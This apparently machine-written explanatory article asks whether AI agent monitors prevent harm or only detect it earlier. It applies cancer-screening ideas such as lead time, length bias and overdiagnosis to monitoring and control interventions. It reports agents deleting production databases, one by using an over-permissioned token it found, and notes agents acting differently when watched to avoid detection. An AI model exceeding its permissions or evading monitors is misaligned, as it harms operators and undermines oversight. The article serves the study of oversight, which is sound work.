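# Measuring whether AI monitors prevent harm or only detect it earlier

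## What an AI monitor does, and what counts as preventing harm

An AI monitor is a program or model that watches an AI agent and raises an alarm when it detects danger. Companies run monitors because agents issue commands, move money, send email and delete files, often faster than a person can follow. Researchers usually rate a monitor by how many dangerous runs it flags and how early it flags them. But a run counts as flagged even if the alarm comes after the damage is done or concerns a mistake that would have caused no harm. Finding out how much harm monitors prevent therefore requires different measurements.

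### Agents, runs and monitors

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or clicking through a website. In the loop described in *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with a goal and a first observation, such as a screenshot. It picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent picks its next action based on the goal and everything recorded so far. Each action with its result is a step, and the full sequence of steps on one task is a run, or trajectory.

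Many monitors come down to a score and a threshold. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, who build monitors for robots, write the score as s(τₜ), where τₜ is the run up to time t. The detection time is the first t at which the score exceeds a threshold δ, or infinity if it never does. A good monitor, on their definition, minimises

false-positive rate + λ × mean detection time on failed runs,

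where a false positive is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded and λ sets the balance between the two aims. Nothing in this objective depends on what happens after the alarm. A monitor that fires early, and whose alarms nobody can act on, does as well by it as one that saves every run.

The score can come from fixed rules, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations, or a language model that reads the run. A language model that rates a run or a step is called a judge. Judges often rate finished runs for a benchmark or an audit, when it is too late to prevent harm. The same model can serve as a monitor if someone connects it to a live run.

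### Before the action or after it

A blocking monitor checks each action before it runs and can stop it. The guard in *Soteria* (2026), for example, adds the agent's proposed tool call to the record as a tentative step without a result, then tests the extended record against a set of safety rules. If the call would break a rule, the guard refuses it and returns a reason. Otherwise the tool runs, and the guard rechecks any rules that depend on the result.

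An after-the-fact monitor reads actions once the agent has carried them out. The one in *Learn then Bet* (2026) can halt a run before the model's next turn, but only after the batch of tool calls that set off the alarm has finished, which is too late to prevent any harm from those calls. Other monitors check the run at intervals in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, points out that a serious misstep can grow into an unrecoverable failure before such a check ends. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) timed five real debugging runs and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, with only 3.1% of the gaps longer than five seconds. That is a small sample from one kind of work, but at that pace an agent would take about six more actions during a ten-second inspection.

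An alarm can change what happens only through the intervention that follows it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* includes the intervention in its definition of real-time failure detection, under which the system flags an anomaly and then halts the agent or passes the case to a person. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for a vendor of such controls, list more options in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*. Their controller can allow a proposed action, allow it under observation, demand missing evidence, send it to a reviewer, pause it or deny it. They propose rollback for effects that have already occurred. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a lighter intervention, which writes a correction into the tool result that the agent is about to read and lets the agent carry on. A monitor's owner can also replace an action with a safer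 one or shut the agent down.

### A database deletion, step by step

Suppose a small company asks an agent to lower its cloud bill by removing whatever nobody uses. The agent's instructions forbid it to change the settings of anything in production, meaning anything real customers depend on. The agent takes a step every 1.5 seconds, and an after-the-fact monitor reviews its steps.

| Time | What happens | Name of the moment |
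|---|---|---|
| 10:00:06 | Step 4: the agent finds a database with little traffic, takes it for a leftover and puts it on its removal list. It holds the company's live orders. | First visible sign |
| 10:00:09 | Step 6: the agent switches off the database's deletion protection. | Violating step |
| 10:00:12 | Step 8: the agent deletes the database, along with the backups stored beside it. | Last preventable step |
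| 10:00:20 | The monitor flags the run. | Alarm |
| 10:02:00 | An engineer reads the alert and suspends the agent, which has moved on to old disks. | Intervention takes effect |
| 10:45:00 | A customer rings to say that orders are failing. | Discovery without a monitor |

The case is invented, but it is close to real ones. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents a test task that begins "Tidy up prod" and tells them to remove everything outside a short list. They also recount three real losses. An agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database during a declared code freeze in July 2025. Another, at DataTalks.Club, destroyed a database and its automated snapshots. A third, working for the software firm PocketOS in April 2026, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the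 storage volume that held both the production database and its backups.

The first three named moments in the table come from *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a blocking monitor to time its interventions. The *signal* is the first step at which the risk is observable from the run so far. The *boundary* is the step whose execution violates the policy. The *last preventable step* is the latest step at which intervening still prevents the harm. The three always fall in that order, though they can coincide. An intervention is warranted anywhere from the signal to the last preventable step. In the example, that window runs from step 4 to step 8, about six seconds.

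A blocking monitor can use the whole window because it holds the delete command at step 8 before the command executes. An after-the-fact monitor has to fire based on what it has read by step 7, and its intervention has to take effect before step 8 runs. In the table, it fires eight seconds too late to save the database, but almost 45 minutes before the customer calls. The time between the alarm and when someone would have noticed anyway is the monitor's lead time.

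The last step at which harm can be prevented depends on what the responder can do. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with simulated robot arms, by restoring failed runs to earlier points and trying again from there. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed runs had a point from which the robot could continue unaided and meet the paper's standard of a roughly even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery manoeuvre raised that number to 34. The same principle applies to databases. In all three of the real cases above, the deleted data was recovered, once through the platform's rollback, once from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally, and once from the hosting provider's own backups, although Partnership on AI lists deleting data among the irreversible actions. Kaya and colleagues observe that each time, a layer the agent could not reach saved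 the data. If the company in the example had such a copy, the last chance to prevent permanent loss would come long after step 8.

### Averted harm

Averted harm is a difference between two totals:

averted harm = total harm without the monitor − total harm with the monitor.

Both totals cover the same full set of tasks, including runs the monitor never flagged. The total with the monitor also includes any harm the monitor causes. If a thousand tidying jobs would destroy ten databases without a monitor, but with a monitor they destroy seven and a clumsy intervention destroys another, the monitor has averted the loss of two.

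Adding up harm requires deciding what to count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of agent failures, separates harm that a real party suffered from demonstrations that harm was possible. Kaya and colleagues use a stricter test for damage. They run each database's own undo procedure after the agent's mistake and score only the loss that remains. Even so, in 215 of their 392 trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table. One of the prompts left the copy off the list of things to keep, which nearly amounted to an instruction to delete it. Whether losing the copy counts as harm depends on whether anyone later needs it.

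The length of an outage also matters. At PocketOS the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Counting the records lost after the provider's recovery gives a much smaller harm than counting hours of downtime. The choice of measure also affects how much harm a late alarm can prevent. In the invented run, the engineer starts work 43 minutes before the customer would have called. That may avert harm by shortening the outage by 43 minutes if there is a copy to restore. Otherwise, the company only learns of its loss sooner.

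### Four kinds of flagged run

Flagged runs fall into four groups, according to what the intervention changed.

| Group | In the database example | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | The monitor blocks the delete command, and nothing else would have stopped it. | One database saved |
| Harm not prevented | The alarm comes after the deletion, or the attempt to restore the data fails. | None |
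| No harm was coming | The monitor blocks step 6. Left alone, the agent would have noticed its mistake and deleted nothing. | None |
| Harm caused by the intervention | The monitor halts a harmless run halfway through moving customer records, and some are lost. | More harm than before |

Late alarms are easy to find. Gu and colleagues tested one guard that flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs but only 24.4% in time. Interventions that arrive in time, or that aim to repair the damage afterwards, can still fail. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using recovery mechanisms, such as undo or resuming from a checkpoint, on real agent runs. Only 19 describe a full recovery, while 54 describe a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully worked in one report out of 15. Most of the reports are GitHub complaints, which people write when something breaks,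 so these counts don't measure how often recovery fails overall, but they are reason enough not to count every rollback as a successful recovery.

Agents also fix many of their own mistakes. Duan and colleagues examined 1,403 errors in office and web tasks and found that the agent corrected 725 of them without help. Most such errors are mundane, like typing into the wrong field, and the share may differ for dangerous errors or newer models. Still, if a monitor had interrupted the agent at all 1,403 errors, several hundred of those interventions would have been unnecessary. An alarm about a real fault that would have caused no harm is an overdiagnosis, whereas a false positive is an alarm when there is no fault. Benchmarks count false positives in the monitor's false-alarm rate, but they usually count an overdiagnosis as a successful catch. The labelling rules in *StepSafe*, for example, treat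 an attempted irreversible operation as realised harm even when the environment reports that the attempt failed. Gu and colleagues would thus credit a monitor for stopping a delete command that the server would have rejected.

Interventions can cause harm. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reports a near miss with a rule that ended any run that went on too long, on the assumption that long runs were failing. The designers switched the rule off after deployment data showed that 97.4% of tasks that went past 15 steps succeeded. False warnings can also cause harm. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents finish a piece of work correctly and then told them, falsely, that it had caused a problem. The worst of 14 models damaged its own correct work in 60.06% of runs. The accusations came from simulated colleagues and planted documents, so the figure does not apply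 directly to monitors, but a monitor's false alarm would put a similar message in the agent's context. Hapuarachchi's cases include a programmer who used an undo command on an agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved work with it.

Monitors with the same detection rate, the share of runs with a real fault that they flag, can prevent very different amounts of harm. Suppose three companies each run a thousand tidying jobs. At each company, the agent switches off deletion protection in 50 runs and the monitor flags 40 of them, a detection rate of 80%. At the first company, the agent would have gone on to delete a database in all 50 runs, and the monitor blocks the 40 it flags in time, so it saves 40 databases. At the second, the monitor flags 40 runs only after the deletion, so it saves none. At the third, the monitor blocks promptly, but the agent would have restored the protection by itself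 every time, so the monitor again saves none. If its blocks also ruin two half-finished jobs, averted harm at that company is negative.

Checking the databases afterward would show which monitor acted too late, but it would not distinguish the monitor that saved 40 databases from the one that blocked promptly but saved none. Both leave a record of an alarm, a block and an intact database. They differ in what the agent would have done if it had not been blocked, which cannot be observed once the block has happened.

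Doctors ran into this problem with cancer screening, which tests people without symptoms. One way to judge a screening test is by survival from diagnosis, such as the share of people diagnosed through the test who are alive five years later. The other is to count deaths from that cancer among everyone offered the test, including those who declined it, and compare them with deaths in a similar group that wasn't offered it. Survival can rise while the number of deaths stays the same, because of three errors known as lead time, length-biased sampling and overdiagnosis. Figures about flagged runs resemble survival from diagnosis because both leave out the cases that weren't detected. Averted harm corresponds to the count of deaths among everyone offered the test.

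## Three ways earlier detection can look like benefit

Statisticians began to work out these errors in the late 1960s, while the Health Insurance Plan of Greater New York was testing mammography. Doctors already had tests for tuberculosis, cervical cancer and glaucoma, but little proof that finding a disease early helped patients. In *On the Theory of Screening for Chronic Diseases* (1969), Marvin Zelen and Manning Feinleib wrote that they knew of only a few chronic diseases for which there was unambiguous evidence that early detection helped. Hanley, Liu and Saarela reproduce the page in their talk *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions* (2016). Zelen and Feinleib pointed out that even for cervical cancer, survival had been rising before the smear test came into wide use. They also published *Some Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Screening Programs* (1969).

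### A disease in three states

Zelen and Feinleib's model puts each person in one of three states. *A Review of Estimation of Key Parameters and Lead Time* (Liu, Gaskins and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the model cancer screening researchers commonly follow. The model applies to an agent's run with few changes.

| In screening | In agent monitoring |
|---|---|
| S0: no disease, or none that a test could find | The run shows no danger |
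| Sp: a test could find the disease, but the person has no symptoms | A monitor could detect the danger, but nobody would have noticed it yet |
| Sc: the disease causes symptoms | Someone would notice without a monitor, perhaps because a customer complains |
| Sojourn time: the time spent in Sp | Visible period |
| Lead time: from detection by the test to the moment symptoms would have appeared | From the alarm to the moment someone would have noticed anyway |
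| Sensitivity: the chance that a test finds a disease in Sp | The chance that a check flags a run in its visible period |

In the invented database deletion, the visible period ran for almost 45 minutes, from the removal list to the customer's call, and the last preventable step came six seconds into it. The three-state model does not represent that moment, because it describes how long a danger can go unnoticed, not whether anyone can still do something about it. Zelen and Feinleib wrote only that the *potential* benefit of screening is related to lead time.

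### Lead time

Doctors count survival from the date of diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if the patient dies no later. Take a man whose cancer would cause symptoms at 66 and kill him at 69. If a scan finds the cancer at 62 and treatment doesn't help, he still dies at 69, but his survival goes from three years to seven, and he now counts as a five-year survivor. *The Disease Prevention Illusion*, by Hilda Bastian on PLOS Blogs, points out that the extra years come out of the disease-free part of the patient's life.

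Suppose an agent destroys a database in each of 100 runs, and the loss is complete at step 50. Staff notice the trouble at step 45 without a monitor and at step 30 with one. They then need 25 steps to read the record, agree on what to do and suspend the agent, so they suspend it after the loss in both cases, at step 70 without the monitor and at step 55 with it. The company reports the share of runs "caught at least 10 steps before the loss". The monitor raises this share from 0 to 100%, but the company still loses all 100 databases.

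To save a database, the alarm has to come early enough for the response to finish before the loss:

lead time > step of unaided notice + steps needed to act − step of the loss = 45 + 25 − 50 = 20.

The monitor gives staff 15 more steps to act, which saves no databases here, while 21 more would save them all. Faster staff could also avert all 100 losses with the same monitor. If they could act within 19 steps, the alarm at step 30 would lead to a suspension at step 49. A test of the monitor alone therefore can't show how many losses it averts.

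Average lead time doesn't show whether a monitor prevents harm either. A monitor that gives 25 steps of lead time in half the runs and 5 in the other half also averages 15, but it saves 50 databases. A monitor that gives 19 steps in every run has a higher average but saves none.

Papers on AI monitoring sometimes use "lead time" for the interval between the alarm and the danger, whether or not anyone would have noticed the problem in between. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) defines danger as beginning when a measure of misaligned behaviour first reaches 6%, and lead time as how many training steps before that point the alarm came. In the 24 runs that had both an alarm and a crossing of the 6% threshold, the alarm came before the crossing in 4, at the crossing in 16 and after it in 4, for an average lead time of 0.4 steps. Runs that never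 reached 6% are excluded from the average and count only towards the false-positive results. This is a reasonable way to judge how well an alarm anticipates danger, but it doesn't show how much sooner the alarm came than a person would have noticed the problem.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, separate the two quantities with a simple identity:

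time from alarm to harm = time from alarm to unaided notice + time from unaided notice to harm.

In the database example this is 20 = 15 + 5, and the last 5 steps would have existed without the monitor. Yang and colleagues also construct a case in which a long warning is useless. A doctor suspects a disease and orders a test. A model uses the order to predict the disease perfectly and raises an alarm well before the patient falls ill. The time between alarm and illness can be arbitrarily long, but the doctor always suspects the disease before the alarm.

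An early version of a sepsis alarm from the medical-records company Epic may have relied partly on signs that staff were already planning treatment. Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation that scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The alarm scored 0.62 on all the predictions it made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when the evaluators left out predictions that came after the first sign of treatment planning. The restriction also changes which patients and moments the test covers, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much the alarm relied on the staff's actions. An updated version's score fell only slightly under a comparable restriction, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. A monitor that reads an agent's whole conversation could have the same fault as the early version if it fires when a user asks why the website has gone down.

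Measuring lead time properly requires deciding when people would have noticed the problem without the monitor, which is hard. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing an observable stand-in beforehand, such as the first order for a relevant test, and repeating the analysis with alternatives. A company might use the first worried message in a chat, or the opening of an incident ticket. If staff in the example start to worry at step 45 but open a ticket only at step 60, a company that uses the ticket will calculate a lead time of 30 steps instead of 15.

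Lead time cannot be observed in a case that the test has caught. As Liu and colleagues note, doctors treat a cancer once they have found it, so they never see when symptoms would have appeared. Likewise, an engineer who suspends an agent at step 30 never learns that a colleague would have noticed the problem at step 45. Silent monitoring makes the lead time observable, because the monitor records its alarms, nobody acts on them, and the company can see when its staff notice the problem by themselves, but this requires the company to let the harm happen.

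Average lead time also depends on whether missed cases are counted, since their lead time is zero. A monitor that catches 10 of 100 dangerous runs, each 30 steps early, has an average lead time of 30 steps over the runs it caught and 3 steps over all 100. Some timing scores deliberately leave out missed runs, to separate how promptly a monitor fires from how much it catches. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) defines one such score, the Early Intervention Rate, on which a monitor that caught 10 of 100 dangerous runs could score 100%.

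### Length-biased sampling

A check can catch a dangerous run only during its visible period, so it is more likely to catch dangers that stay visible longer. To see how strong the effect is, suppose a company runs many agents and new dangers become visible at a steady rate of λ per minute. Let T be the length of a visible period and f(t) its probability density over all dangerous runs, including those the monitor will miss.

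Each minute, λ f(t) dt runs begin a visible period of length between t and t + dt. Each stays visible for t minutes, so at any moment about λ t f(t) dt of them are detectable. Summing over all lengths gives a total of λ E[T] detectable runs, where E[T] is the average visible period. Epidemiologists have long used the same relation for disease. *A note on the catch-up time method*, a paper on prostate cancer screening, uses it to estimate the average sojourn time by dividing the number of hidden cases by the rate at which new ones would surface.

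Now make one check, at a random moment, that flags every run in its visible period. The visible periods of the runs it catches have the density

g(t) = t f(t) / E[T].

The factor t is the length bias, which makes the check ten times as likely to catch a run that stays visible for 20 minutes as one that stays visible for 2. The average visible period of the caught runs is the integral of t g(t), which equals E[T²]/E[T]. This is greater than E[T] unless all the visible periods are equal.

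The average lead time follows directly. A check that lands in a visible period is equally likely to land anywhere in it, so on average half of the period is still to come:

mean lead time = E[T²] / (2E[T]) = E[T]/2 + Var(T) / (2E[T]),

where Var(T) is the variance of the visible period.

Hutchison and Shapiro had described this behaviour in 1968, using early data from a trial of breast screening. They estimated that a breast cancer was detectable for an average of 20 months before it would have come to light by itself. If every cancer were alike, they wrote, a single screening would advance diagnosis by an average of half that time, or 10 months. If cancers differed, the average gain would increase in proportion to the variance in their detectable periods. For example, if these periods followed an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones, the variance would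 be 20² = 400 and the average lead time would be 20 months. The extra 10 months would come from finding a larger share of slow cancers, even though the test was no better at detecting cancer.

An example with agents shows how this affects a monitor's record. Of 200 dangerous runs, 100 are slow and stay visible for 20 steps, and 100 are fast and stay visible for 2. The monitor checks every 20 steps, starting at a random point, so it catches all of the slow runs and about a tenth of the fast ones. Suppose that 10% of slow runs and 60% of fast runs end in serious harm, and that the alarms don't change any of these outcomes.

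| | Slow runs | Fast runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Runs the monitor catches | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Caught runs that end in serious harm | 10 | 6 | 16 (14.5%) |
| Runs the monitor misses | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Missed runs that end in serious harm | 0 | 54 | 54 (60%) |

Seventy runs end in serious harm with or without the monitor, but caught runs do so about a quarter as often as missed ones. A manager who compared caught and missed runs would conclude that the monitor prevents most of the harm in the runs it flags. The average lead time also looks respectable. The formula gives 202/22, or 9.2 steps, which is close to the 10 steps a slow run gets but far from the one step a fast run gets if the monitor catches it.

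The comparison favours the monitor because the fast runs in this example are also the more harmful ones. That is a natural assumption for cancer, where a fast-growing tumour quickly leads to death, but an agent's fast runs could be more or less harmful than its slow ones. Deleting a database takes one step, but so does a harmless typing error, and an agent that slowly gathers access rights it shouldn't have may cause the largest loss. If the two harm rates were swapped, 55% of caught runs and 10% of missed runs would end in serious harm, and an equally useless monitor would seem to make things worse.

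Safety violations are much more common in some kinds of work than in others. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), agents broke safety rules in all 100 runs of research-and-communication tasks and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 4 of 90 system-administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. The two riskier kinds of work supplied 180 of the 186 violations, so an average warning time across all violations would mostly reflect those two. For research-and-communication tasks, *SafetyDrift* also identifies early states in which an agent has more than an 85% chance of a violation within the next five steps if nobody intervenes. The paper calls these states "points of no return", which is confusing because an intervention might still work. It finds none for system administration or debugging. Violations there may come without warning, or six cases may be too few to show a pattern.

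The lead-time formula also treats a check as equally reliable throughout the visible period. Signs of danger are usually fainter at the start, as when an odd entry on a removal list gives weaker evidence than a command to switch off deletion protection. Liu and colleagues review models in which a test becomes more likely to find a cancer the longer the cancer has been there. If the chance of detection rises linearly from zero at the start of the visible period to 100% at the end, a caught run has on average a third of its visible period left instead of half. In the example, the average lead time falls from 9.2 steps to 6.1, and the monitor catches half as many runs. The mix of slow and fast runs it catches stays the same, so the bias in the harm figures remains.

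### Overdiagnosis

The dangers discussed so far each have a detectable period that ends when someone notices them. Zelen and Feinleib also studied a disease that may never leave the hidden state. Cases that never leave it remain detectable for as long as the person lives, so they are the easiest to catch.

*Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) defines overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a condition that would otherwise never have caused symptoms or death. Some cancers stop growing or shrink, which is equivalent to the agent restoring the deletion protection by itself. Others grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first, which is equivalent to the server rejecting the agent's delete command.

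Earlier detection makes overdiagnosis more likely. Welch and Black note that even a fast-growing cancer can be overdiagnosed if doctors find it when it is very small or when the patient has little time left to live. Similarly, if a monitor fires on the faintest sign of trouble rather than on the delete command, there is a greater chance that the agent would have corrected itself or that another safeguard would have stepped in.

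Checking whether a fault is real can expose a false positive but not an overdiagnosis. If the monitor raised an alarm about a test database whose settings the agent was free to change, a reviewer could find the mistake by looking up the database. In an overdiagnosis, the fault is real, just as an overdiagnosed patient's tumour meets every pathological criterion. The record confirms that the agent switched off the protection on a live system and that its instructions forbade it.

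Suppose a monitor flags 100 violations in a month, and reviewers confirm that all 100 are real. Without intervention, 30 of them would have led to harm, and the company intervenes in time to prevent half of those harms. It reports 100 harms averted, but the true number is 15. Of the other 85 alarms, 15 came too late and 70 were overdiagnoses, meaning the violations wouldn't have led to harm. Intervening in those 70 runs couldn't help, but it could do damage. If one in ten of those interventions caused a harm as bad as those the monitor prevents, the net number of harms averted would fall to 8.

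Making the monitor more sensitive can improve its record without preventing any more harm. Of the 100 flagged runs, 85 end without harm. If a lower threshold flags another 100 real violations, none of which would have caused harm, then 185 of 200 flagged runs end without harm. The success rate rises from 85% to 92.5%, but the monitor still averts 15 harms. Welch told Nogueira (2020) in an interview that the same thing happens in medicine, where the typical patient does better with more detection because the group of people with the disease now includes many who were never in danger from it.

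Overdiagnosis also makes a test popular. Welch and Black describe a cycle in which more and more people know someone who seems to "owe their life" to early detection, and so more people want the test. Other writers on screening had named this the popularity paradox, because a test that produces more overdiagnosis also produces more grateful patients. PLOS Blogs notes that we usually can't know what would have happened otherwise, but this doesn't weaken the feeling of a narrow escape. A company's security team could easily get into the same cycle. Each of the 100 alarms yields a believable story about the monitor stopping an agent from destroying something, and 85 of the stories are wrong. The team then uses these stories as evidence when it asks for money to extend the monitor to more agents.

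How much overdiagnosis is possible depends on how many harmless faults there are to find. Welch and Black call this stock of hidden disease the reservoir, and they gauge its size from autopsies of people who died of other causes. In one series of 101 autopsies, pathologists examined the thyroid gland in slices 2.5 millimetres apart and found cancer in 36% of Finnish adults. They concluded that with thin enough slices they would find it in nearly everyone. The lifetime risk of dying of thyroid cancer, or of having it spread through the body, is about 0.1%. If a test found every cancer in the reservoir, the share of overdiagnosis would be roughly

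(reservoir − lifetime risk) / reservoir = (36 − 0.1) / 36 = 99.7%.

Agents may have a large reservoir too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Levy and colleagues (2025) of web agents that managed code repositories and carried out shopping operations under a written safety policy. Nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully involved a violation of the policy. Success meant finishing the task, so some of these violations may have done damage that the score didn't count. But suppose that 40% of a company's runs contain a violation and 1% end in harm. By the same formula, a monitor that flagged every violation would overdiagnose at least 97.5% of the runs it flagged. The share would be higher if some of the harm came from runs without a visible violation.

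Doctors can't tell which of their patients they have overdiagnosed, because the only proof is a patient who is never treated and dies of something else. But they can measure the total by comparing screened and unscreened groups. If screening merely brings diagnoses forward, the unscreened group catches up over the years as its cancers cause symptoms. For Welch and Black, the best evidence of overdiagnosis is an excess of cancers that persists in the screened group. From such trials, they estimate that about a quarter of the breast cancers detected by mammography are overdiagnosed. A company could apply the method to 2,000 similar jobs by acting on the monitor's alarms in half of them and running the other half without the monitor. If the monitor finds 100 violations in the first half, and only 30 ever come to light in the second through the trouble they cause, the remaining 70 are overdiagnoses.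 The company would have to wait as long as the slowest danger takes to surface, which might be months for a badly configured backup.

It is easier to ask an AI judge which of the flagged violations would have done harm, but the judge may exaggerate. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared an AI judge with clinicians in an audit of the decisions that clinical AI systems made on the way to a diagnosis. The judge rated 50.0% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' reference standard. When the judge gave the most severe harm rating, the reference standard was lower 71.0% of the time. A company that used such a judge to estimate averted harm could easily get double the figure clinicians would give. The clinicians' figure is also uncertain, because they agreed with one another less about harm than about anything else they rated, and they too were estimating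 what a decision could have led to without seeing the outcome.

One remedy that Welch and Black suggest is to wait for a clearer sign before treating. Doctors who find a small spot on a lung scan generally check that it is growing before they take a biopsy, and a monitor can wait in the same way. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent switches off a database's protection at step 6, and that in 30 of them it then issues the delete command at step 8. A blocking monitor that acts at step 6 interrupts 100 runs to save 30 databases. One that waits until step 8 interrupts only 30 runs and saves the same 30 databases. It scores worse on every measure of earliness but has no overdiagnoses. Waiting saves fewer databases if the monitor sometimes fails to recognise the later sign. If it misses one delete command in ten, it saves 27 databases, and the company has to decide whether saving the other 3 would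 justify 73 more interruptions. The monitor could also respond more mildly to the first sign. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) recommends against treating early warnings as automatic stops, because some of the runs that trigger them recover.

### Where agents differ from patients

The comparison with cancer can make a late alarm look less useful than it is, because an agent can do harm several times in one run, whereas a patient dies only once. Suppose an agent would delete one database at each of steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, but an alarm leads to its suspension at step 25. The alarm is too late by any measure based on whether the monitor fired before harm began, but it still saves three of the five databases. In the invented deletion, the agent had already moved on to old disks when the engineer suspended it. If one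 of those disks had held something the company needed, the alarm might have saved it, even though it came too late for the database.

Harms to a company also vary in size far more than the deaths in a screening trial, each of which counts as one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* contrasts a coding agent that makes a small syntax error with one that deletes an entire Git branch, a line of saved work on a project. A measure that records only whether the task failed treats the two alike. Suppose each harm averted by the monitor that averts 15 a month would have caused an hour of disruption. A rival that averts only one harm, a week-long outage, has prevented 168 hours of disruption. Which monitor ranks higher depends on whether the company counts incidents or hours.

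Length bias changes when checks are more frequent. Screening programmes test people at intervals of a year or more, while a monitor can inspect every step. In the example with 100 slow and 100 fast runs, a monitor that checked each step would catch all 200, removing the bias in which runs it catches. But suppose the harm comes at the end of the visible period and an intervention takes five steps to have an effect. The monitor can then prevent the 10 harms in slow runs, which give it 20 steps, but none of the 60 in fast runs, which give it 2, so it averts a seventh of the harm. At the pace of the database example, five steps last seven and a half seconds. A person would take longer to intervene and so would do worse. A blocking monitor avoids the delay, but it has to recognise a fast danger from one or two steps of evidence, while a slow danger gives it many more chances.

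Unlike a tumour, which grows the same way whatever the screening schedule, an agent can react to being watched. If its instructions mention a monitor, it may avoid actions it would otherwise have taken, or take them in ways that are harder to detect. The monitor would then avert or provoke some harm in runs that never set off an alarm. A study of only flagged runs would miss this, which is another reason to measure averted harm across all runs.

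Agents are also easier to study than patients in one important respect, because a researcher can sometimes restore a run to the step before the alarm, let it continue without the intervention, and see whether any harm follows. Doctors can't go back and see what would have happened to an overdiagnosed patient without treatment, so medicine had to follow large groups of people for years to find out what early detection achieves.

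## Medical trials of screening and alarms

In a screening trial, researchers assign people at random to a group that gets the offer of a test or to a comparison group that doesn't. They keep every participant in the assigned group, including those who never turn up, a rule called intention to screen. They then count deaths from the day of assignment and divide by everyone in the group:

deaths prevented per person offered the test = D₀/N₀ − D₁/N₁,

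where D₁ of the N₁ people offered the test die of the disease, as do D₀ of the N₀ people in the comparison group.

This formula doesn't use the date of diagnosis, so lead time can't affect it. Length-biased sampling doesn't distort it either, because random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of fast and slow cancers, and deaths from cancers that the test missed also count. Overdiagnosis adds patients but not deaths, and since N counts everyone in the group, the extra patients don't lower the death rate.

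Trials have to offer screening at random because people who volunteer for tests differ from people who don't. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports on a British trial in which 40% of ovarian cancer patients who had volunteered but were not screened in the trial survived five years, against 37% of comparable patients nationally. If researchers had compared screened volunteers with the general public, they would have attributed that difference to the test.

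Counting people who skip the test makes the benefit look smaller. If a test prevents a quarter of deaths among those who take it and 80% of people do, deaths in the whole group fall by about 20%. Researchers accept this because leaving out the people who skip the test could bias the comparison, since people who choose to be tested may differ in health from those who don't.

### Longer survival, the same number of deaths

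*Lung cancer screening*, a review of imaging and blood markers, gives the results of an early British trial, published in 1968. The trial gave 29,723 men a chest X-ray every six months for three years, and 25,311 others an X-ray only at the start and the end. Five-year survival was 23% for patients whose cancer the screening found and 6% for patients in the comparison group. But 62 men died of lung cancer in the group X-rayed every six months and 59 in the comparison group, and the annual death rates did not differ significantly.

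The Mayo Lung Project, which began in 1971, gave the same result with a more intensive programme. *Lung Cancer Mortality in the Mayo Lung Project*, by Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues, describes the trial of 9,211 male smokers. Doctors offered half of them a chest X-ray and a sputum test for cancer cells every four months for six years, and advised the other half to have the same tests once a year. The trial therefore compared frequent screening with occasional screening.

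Doctors found 206 lung cancers in the frequently screened group and 160 in the other. *Lung Cancer Screening*, a review of the American evidence, reports 122 and 115 lung cancer deaths in the two groups respectively. Frequent screening had not reduced the number of deaths, but the share of diagnosed patients who died of lung cancer was 59% with it and 72% without it. Among patients who had early-stage tumours surgically removed, median survival was 16.0 years in the frequently screened group and 5.0 years in the other. Marcus and colleagues followed the men through 1996 and still found no reduction in lung cancer deaths.

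They suggested that some of the extra cancers were overdiagnoses, but others disagree. Shi, Tian and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results*, simulated the trial to test which assumptions best fit the real figures. Adding harmless cancers barely improved the fit (p = 0.79), while letting the frequently screened men start with a higher risk of cancer improved it significantly (p = 0.02). If those men really were at higher risk, screening could have prevented some deaths even though both groups had equal numbers of deaths. However, they smoked only about half a cigarette a day more than the other men, and adjusting for four risk factors in an earlier analysis had not changed the trial's result. The simulation can't settle whether there was overdiagnosis, because doctors treated the cancers they found and nobody saw which would have stayed harmless.

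### A test that did reduce deaths

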